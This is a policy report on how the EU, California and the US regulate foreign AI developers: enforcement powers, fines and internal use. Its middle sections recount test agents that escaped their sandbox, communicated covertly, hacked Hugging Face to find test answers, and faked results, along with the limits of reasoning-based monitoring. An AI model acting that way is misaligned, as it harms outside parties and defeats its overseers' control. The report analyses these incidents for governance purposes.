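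The Turkish firm would have to persuade the developer to cooperate, choose another model or leave the EU market. The rule therefore gives companies that sell in Europe a reason to avoid models whose developers refuse to follow EU law. Translators in Germany get some protection from an undocumented model, but the EU still has no influence over how the company in Singapore trains it.

### Duties of a foreign provider

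The European Commission divides model providers into three groups. Most duties are lighter for open-source models, but only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model without payment and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The lighter duties do not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models.

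| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
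| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, how the developer trained and tested it, and how much computing power and energy this took. The developer has to provide it only if requested by the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The developer must also give separate documentation to firms that build on the model, even if they don't ask for it.

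A foreign developer must appoint its representative in writing before it places the model on the market. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the technical documentation exists and that the developer has met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions, either alongside the developer or in its place. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Officials therefore have a contact in Europe who holds the documentation, but any fine for the developer's failings falls on the developer itself.

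The open-source exemption removes even this contact for smaller models from abroad. If Moonshot makes Kimi K3 available in Europe, though, the exemption is unlikely to cover that model, the Chinese open-weight model that prompted the American debate on import rules. The exemption excludes models that pose systemic risk, and the Act counts a model as posing such risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers ranked Kimi K3 above leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic in blind tests of programming, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

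Developers of such models have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission expects them to estimate their training compute before the main training run begins. If the company in the earlier example planned to sell its model in Europe, it would report its estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and explain how it calculated it.

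The company may argue that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests, for instance by submitting benchmark results. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept good safeguards as grounds for an exemption, since in its view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. It can also place a model trained with less compute in this category if the model is equally capable or has a comparable impact.

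These duties extend a long way into a foreign company's operations. For example, protecting a model from theft includes protecting the physical infrastructure it runs on, which may be a data centre in Texas.

### From a conversation to a recall

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. It treats technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and uses its formal powers when talking isn't enough. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out what those powers are:

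- **Requests for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and other evidence that a developer is following the rules.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents aren't enough, or independent scientists warn of a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must provide access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code.
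- **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. In extreme cases it can have the developer restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
- **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can sometimes avoid an order by promising to fix the problem. The Commission can then make the promise legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

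Because the fines depend on worldwide turnover, a developer can't reduce them by selling little in Europe. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies instead, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover.

Most of the developers subject to the law are on other continents, but officials can use most of these powers from Brussels because they can read documents and test a hosted model from anywhere. Physical inspections, however, are limited to the EU. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office detailed inspection powers over certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but officials may enter only premises "located in the Union". These powers also apply to the systems, not the models underneath them.

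### Four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler. His firm represents model providers, so he probably saw some of the requests himself. He reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

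The Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 companies. It has not named them, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. So the Commission is already using its powers on companies outside the EU, and it has not singled out American companies.

News reports differ slightly on what the Commission asked. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying the questions were mostly about safety and copyright. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and that some developers of the most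 advanced models also had to answer questions about security.

The copyright questions went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't replied to informal enquiries. The security questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor a model after release. Some leading developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A developer that ignores a request can expect a second one, and a fine if it ignores that too.

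The Commission has also threatened stronger action. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By early December it had done none of these things and had not fined any foreign model provider under the Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still studying OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to further questions about AI agents that broke out of tests, and might open formal investigations in December or January.

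Four months without a fine is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, an EU law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against X, within months of the rules taking effect, and soon opened others against companies including TikTok and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph believes the cases persuaded platforms to take the law more seriously.

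A shortage of staff is a better reason for doubt. Just before the powers took effect, The Next Web reported that the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar count of 40 people working on AI safety. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists, but they are advisers rather than full-time investigators.

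Before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to several of the models the Office was supposed to supervise, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now demand access, but it still needs enough people who know what to look for and has to check developers' claims about themselves. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, calls for more capacity to verify what developers report about their computing power and test results.

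### Clearview's unpaid fines

EU rules are hardest to enforce against a company with no assets in Europe to seize. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a search engine for identifying people, which it sells mainly to police forces. The company has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there, but its database includes many Europeans.

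Several European regulators have fined Clearview under the GDPR. Italy, Greece and France each imposed €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview hadn't shown that it was obeying the first decision. The Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview is not known to have paid any of the total, about €96 million. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unenforceable, and he may well be right, because American courts generally refuse to collect other countries' fines. The Dutch regulator responded by looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

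Britain's case against Clearview shows that winning the legal argument does not solve this problem. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, fined the company about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because it thought British data protection law did not cover Clearview's work, which was only for foreign law enforcement and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the law did cover Clearview, since its work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal. The ruling strengthens the view that a country may regulate a company with no presence there, but the regulator would still have to find a way to collect any fine.

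EU rules are much easier to enforce against most leading AI developers than against Clearview. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have European subsidiaries and many paying customers in the EU. National courts in the EU can enforce the Commission's fines against the companies' assets there. These companies also want to keep selling to Europeans, while Clearview used Europeans' photographs but didn't need them as customers.

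A developer with European customers but no European assets is an intermediate case. The company in the earlier example made $150 million a year in a market and chose to comply with a safety rule that cost it $40 million. Suppose that market is the EU and the company's worldwide turnover is $10 billion. The Commission could also fine it up to $300 million, which equals two years of its European profits. The company might do better to leave, and with no assets in the EU, it could probably avoid paying. A moderate order backed by the threat of exclusion from the market may therefore achieve more against such a company than a large fine.

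Like country C in the earlier example, the EU has the least power over a foreign developer that publishes its weights and earns nothing in Europe. The Commission could make the model less attractive to European businesses by declaring that it breaks the rules, but the developer might ignore any order, as Clearview ignored the fines.

Local representatives don't solve this problem either. The GDPR already requires many foreign companies to have one, and Italy's regulator ordered Clearview to appoint one when it fined the company. A company that won't pay a fine has little reason to obey that order. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, nevertheless takes a similar approach. It requires foreign AI companies above certain revenue or user thresholds to appoint a local representative if they have no office in the country. The maximum fine for not doing so is 30 million won,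 or roughly $20,000. For a large developer, this is probably less than a representative would cost, so compliance depends mainly on the developer's wish to stay on good terms with the South Korean government.

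## Whether the danger begins before a model is sold

The EU has influence over most foreign developers because they want to sell their models in Europe. That influence can come too late if a model does damage while its developer is still building or testing it. This risk is the strongest argument against relying on conditions of sale. Until recently, the argument rested mainly on predictions, but in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

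### How an unreleased model can do harm

In early 2025, most developers' safety policies focused on testing a model shortly before its release. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, objected in *AI Models Can Be Dangerous before Public Deployment* (2025) that a powerful model can endanger the public while still inside the company. Stix and colleagues (2025) examined the problem at greater length in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on internal deployment.

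The simplest danger is theft. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the safeguards the developer would have added to a public service. The July incident suggests that even a leading developer's network is hard to defend. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. They were trying to pass a test, but a human intruder with similar access might have looked for weights.

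An insider can misuse a model without stealing it. Employees sometimes work with versions that have fewer safeguards than the ones customers get, and an employee could use one to plan a cyberattack. Stix and colleagues also worry that the people who run the company, with a far better model than anyone else has, could gain economic or political power before outsiders knew the model existed. This danger is still largely theoretical.

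A model can also act outside the limits of a test without being told to. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, acted against their users' intentions or faked results. The total includes faked results, which are much less serious than breakouts, so it is a poor measure of how often models escape.

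Finally, developers use their models to build better ones. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) gives several examples. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop later ones. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve made the training of its own underlying models more efficient. OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026. Stix and colleagues fear that a model with goals its developer didn't intend could influence its successors, while people understood less and less of the work.

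All of this can happen before a market country has a product to examine. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's early 2026 estimate that developers' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Two months is a short time for a regulator, but it is long enough for software to do harm, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a few days.

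### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. It used ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such requests and left out some of the protections it gives customers, because it can't measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to try.

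A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of an attack on other companies' systems during a test. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and go online, and searched the other companies' systems for answers to the test. Thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Of the tasks they discussed during the attack, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these may have had no solution.

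Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share models and datasets. The agents ran commands on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging system. In a statement first published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on other online services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

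Hugging Face itself noticed and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI had no security alert about the suspicious activity until 19 July, and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who responded to a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

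Afterwards OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, delayed its most advanced training runs and introduced closer monitoring. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Under its new procedures, staff must stop a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring relies on the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that research by Anthropic and others has found this reasoning doesn't always reveal a model's real motives.

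Most of these facts come from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how people understand the incident. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated separately, but they had only six days on OpenAI's premises. The damage was far short of a catastrophe. Even so, an unreleased model harmed an outside company without a human directing it, and no condition of sale applied to that model.

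OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A model can therefore be much more dangerous in the laboratory than in the product customers get. This strengthens the case against relying on product tests, because an inspector who tested only the finished product would learn little about the risk OpenAI took while preparing it.

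Laws that require tests before release can add to the risk a model poses during development. To find out whether a model could help with cyberattacks, a developer has to let it try, often with its safeguards reduced. A government that demands the results should also set rules for how developers run the tests.

Anthropic had a similar problem that summer, with a simpler cause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that staff accidentally gave models internet access during testing, and that the models then broke into three outside organisations. Better procedures might have prevented that.

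Internal use can also make a model safer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks. They discovered new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and designed new tests. If a law had banned internal use, customers might have been the first to find those failures.

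### The September pause

OpenAI's new precautions did not prevent another escape. During a training run, an agent got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October. Later that month, it said that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

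OpenAI had already conceded in August that as models become more capable, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally ..." (Constellation Research's *OpenAI*). Its decision to stop the run in September was sensible but voluntary. If the company had carried on, a government in Europe or Asia could have threatened to keep the finished model off its market but could not have halted the run.

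### Internal use under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not state whether it covers AI that a developer uses but does not sell. Pistillo considers the question open but finds several ways the Act could apply. The case for applying it is stronger for AI systems than for the models inside them.

Suppose an American developer with an office in Dublin has an unreleased coding assistant built on its newest model. If engineers in Dublin use the assistant, the developer has arguably "put it into service", because the Act's definition includes supplying a system for the developer's "own use in the Union". It may also count as a deployer located in the EU. If only engineers in San Francisco use the assistant but they send its output to colleagues in Dublin to build on, the rule on output used in the EU could apply. If both the assistant and its output stay in San Francisco, none of these provisions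 applies.

Article 2(1) poses a difficulty because it covers models only when a developer places them on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Recital 97 offers a way round this, because it treats a model as having been placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Developers rarely use bare weights, since a model needs an interface and other software before it can do much work. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the same analysis, concludes that the recital would bring most internal use of such models within the Act. The coding assistant in Dublin would then trigger duties for the model as well, including testing it and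 protecting it from theft.

Pistillo also argues that a narrower reading would produce a strange result, because the Act would then cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the company's most powerful general model.

This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a recital, which can't override the Act's articles. The recital also exempts a developer from duties for a model it uses only in internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This exception probably covers a model that tidies up laboratory notes, but probably not one that writes much of the code for the company's next chatbot.

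"Placing on the market" could also be read to include any use within the developer's own business. Pistillo has doubts about this reading because it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

### The exclusions for research and testing

Two further provisions limit the Act for both systems and models. Article 2(6) excludes AI "specifically developed" and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service.

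Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly because the words "specifically" and "sole" suggest that a company can't use this exclusion for a general model that also helps with commercial work. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which has no such exemption once a system is in service. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's regulation on chemicals. There, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes improving a product or scaling up its manufacture.

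On this view, Article 2(6) could exempt a model that researchers train with a deliberate fault to see whether safety training removes it. It would not exempt a model that helps a developer use its chips more efficiently. The line between these examples is unclear. Much good science is done on a very large scale, as at the particle physics laboratory CERN, and a discovery made from curiosity may later improve a commercial model. The GDPR's preamble also describes scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work.

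Pistillo argues that Article 2(8) excludes only work done before a model's first deployment of any kind, so the exclusion ends once the company's own employees start using the model for their jobs. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers all earlier work, from the first experiments to safety training, or only some of these steps.

| Provision | Internal AI system | Internal general-purpose model |
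|---|---|---|
| Put into service for own use in the EU | Probably covered | Not covered directly |
| Output used in the EU | Probably covered | Not covered directly |
| Recital 97 | Not needed | Covered if built into a system that the developer puts into service, with an exception for some internal processes |
| Article 2(6), scientific research | Excluded if this is its only purpose | Excluded if this is its only purpose |
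| Article 2(8), testing and development | Excluded until the developer puts it into service or on the market | Excluded until it is on the market, directly or through recital 97 |

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's research model appears to fall outside the Act. The company was evaluating the model, had not released it and did not plan to, which closely fits the plain meaning of Article 2(8). Pistillo's arguments about internal deployment would help the European Commission only if OpenAI's staff had also started using the model for ordinary work.

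The Commission has a better case with GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI released it in July, the month of the attack. If Sol was already on the EU market when its agents took part in the attack, OpenAI was no longer testing it "prior to" its release. OpenAI could reply that the version it was testing, which refused fewer requests, was different from the one it sold. Sol also played a smaller part than the research model, although its agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

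The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before its powers over model providers began (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In September it was looking into how OpenAI agents had taken over a German website. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report and had seen "many losses of control recently" (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). On 9 October the AI Office's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on such incidents, according to the European Commission.

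OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, describes the two cases as the first test of the limits of the AI Act. The AI Office wanted to know how the companies contain and test their models. According to Stanciuc, it also asked whether the agents had attacked any organisations based in the EU. Such an attack could matter for the rule on output used in the EU, although a company that is attacked is hardly "using" the attacker's output in the ordinary sense.

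The Commission could argue that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers who discussed the case in October thought that the Act's research exemption covered the tests. OpenAI might also object that the attack took place before 2 August, although the duties had applied for a year by then. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, so nobody yet knows which reading it will adopt or whether a court would accept it.

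If the Commission succeeds, a company that sells models in Europe may have to justify how it runs tests in California. If it fails, the EU would need to amend the Act to regulate such tests, or limit its rules to models that developers intend to sell.

### California's clearer duty

Most of this argument doesn't arise under SB 53, because the law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above its computing threshold, even if they have sold nothing. A large developer's published framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of its frontier models. Pistillo contrasts this wording with the AI Act, which doesn't mention internal use. OpenAI's research model would be covered if OpenAI had trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if no customer ever saw it.

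California's duty is clearer than the European one but less demanding. Each company writes its own framework, and a developer could plausibly decide that an attack like the one on Hugging Face falls below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty per violation is also far lower than the fine a large developer could face under the AI Act, if the Act applied.

### Duties over a model's whole life

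People who favour market-access rules can answer much of this by pointing out that a condition of sale can cover how a company behaved before the sale, as the EU's copyright rule already does. A government could therefore tell developers that it will admit a model only if they have secured the weights, monitored internal use and run dangerous tests safely from the beginning.

The EU has gone some way towards regulating models before they are sold. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show compliance, applies this duty to the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is compatible with Article 2(8) if the duties concern models that the developer eventually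 sells. A developer would then have to show that it had managed the risks of a released model throughout, but would have no such duty for a model it abandoned.

Such duties do influence companies abroad. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the company's practices for models that the AI Act covers, alongside the safety framework it wrote for itself. But a written framework is weak evidence of safer behaviour. OpenAI ran the ExploitGym tests without its usual monitoring when it was already selling models in Europe and the Act's duties had been in force for 11 months. The Commission couldn't yet impose fines, so companies may take more care from now on.

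Even well-enforced duties of this kind don't cover a model that the developer never sells. The model that did most of the damage was one that OpenAI kept for research. A market country could require any company selling a model there to meet security and monitoring standards for all its models, including unreleased ones. This would resemble the company-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, with exclusion from the market as the threat behind it.

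That broader demand would cost developers more. In the earlier example, a company earned $150 million a year in country B and accepted a safety rule that cost it $40 million. Standards for all its research would slow its work everywhere, not only on the models it sold in B. If those standards cost $200 million a year, the company would do better to leave. The EU's market might be large enough for it to insist on such standards, but Brazil's or Kenya's probably would not be. In August, OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" from its own new controls, which suggests that the costs can be large.

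A developer that does not sell in a country has no reason to accept any of these conditions. It might sell only to customers at home, or work for its own country's armed forces. It could also keep its best model for internal use because speeding up research earns more than subscriptions would. Someone could still steal the model's weights, and the developer's AI agents could still attack a hospital in another country. That country could punish anyone responsible who came within its reach, but it could not use a sales ban against a developer that sells nothing there.

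Even when a developer sells abroad, foreign regulators depend heavily on it to tell them what happens inside its laboratory. The July attack became public because Hugging Face noticed it, three days before OpenAI's own alert. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, officials in Brussels might have learned only what the company chose to report. American officials could have gone to the laboratory to investigate, if American law gave them that power.

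## When the developer's own government controls foreign access

American officials have strong power over what an AI developer exports, whatever they may do inside its laboratory. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used that power against two Anthropic models already on the market.

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed a much gentler measure, Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of new models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cybersecurity abilities. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

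The order adds that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for developing, releasing or distributing AI models. An essay in Just Security argued that, even without this disclaimer, the administration could lawfully have created one only under an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The Commerce Department then relied on an existing statute. The disclaimer didn't prevent this, because it limits only how officials may read that part of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws.

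### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of the order's opponents. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off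 for everyone, including Americans.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Access to Mythos also resumed, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for more of its American and foreign partners.

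### Two accounts of the danger

Both sides agree that a company working with Anthropic had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how dangerous this was. Anthropic later confirmed that the company was Amazon.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused. He said the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety. On this account, the government issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort.

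Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a misunderstanding. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only spoken evidence. It had seen the bypass method reveal only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that recalling a model over such a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It still added a safeguard that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but also causes the model to refuse more harmless programming requests.

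Anthropic published more evidence than the government did, but much of it came from tests of its own product. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. But Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported ability to support attacks gave officials some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use them. Lutnick's public explanation for lifting the controls was vague. He said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

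The government's earlier dispute with Anthropic makes its motives harder to judge. In February and March, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, told federal agencies to stop using its products and forbade defence contractors to do business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record for those measures "slim". Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This is good reason to suspect retaliation, though Anthropic's model could still be dangerous.

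### What counts as an export

American companies need a licence to export certain goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, usually sets these requirements by publishing rules. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. BIS has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. BIS's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, which was unprecedented.

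Commerce cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second justifies a rule that also applied to civilians in countries like Norway. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that the letter didn't identify any military intelligence use for the models.

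The US "deemed export" rule treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule doesn't apply to releases to US permanent residents.

A model's weights fit these rules well, because anyone who obtains them has the technology itself. But Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users. Rozenshtein expects it would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers who might have been needed to fix the problem.

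Someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In 2016 it added that "potential access" to technology is not a release. The Harvard Law Review essay compares hosted models with object code, the form of a program that computers run. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, an answer is not a release of the model just because someone might copy the model's abilities by distillation.

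The table compares the usual reading of the rules with the June letter.

| What happens | Usual reading | June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sends Fable's weights to a data centre in Toronto | Export | Licence required |
| An Indian engineer on a work visa copies the weights in San Francisco | Deemed export to India | Licence required |
| A bank in Madrid uses Fable through the API | Probably not an export | Licence required |
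| A Brazilian student in Texas uses Fable in a browser | Probably not a deemed export | Licence required |

Even the first two would normally need a licence only if BIS had placed export controls on the weights. A Biden administration rule did that for some weights, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer that helped someone build tools for a cyberattack might itself be an export. That would justify controls on dangerous answers but not on recipes or translations. To ban all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the two, and the two sides disputed this. The letter also targeted the models and didn't mention any particular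 kind of answer.

Sanctions law would not have been a better basis. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services for Russia, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. For now, the government has a plausible legal basis for blocking the export of model weights, but a doubtful one for cutting off foreign access to a hosted service.

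### The bill and the lawsuit

Congress has considered giving Commerce clearer authority through a bill that would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled items, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, and was still pending at the end of June.

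Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress believed Commerce lacked this power. BIS had said for years that cloud services were not exports, which supports that reading, although legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power an agency already has. Even if the bill passed, Commerce would have to show that a model was a controlled item before regulating remote access to it.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on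 whether using a hosted model is an export, so Commerce could issue a similar order, which could disrupt thousands of businesses and end before a court decides whether it is lawful.

### Requests that are hard to refuse

Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the controls. Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. The law firm Spencer Fane represented Legion, but it fairly objects that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

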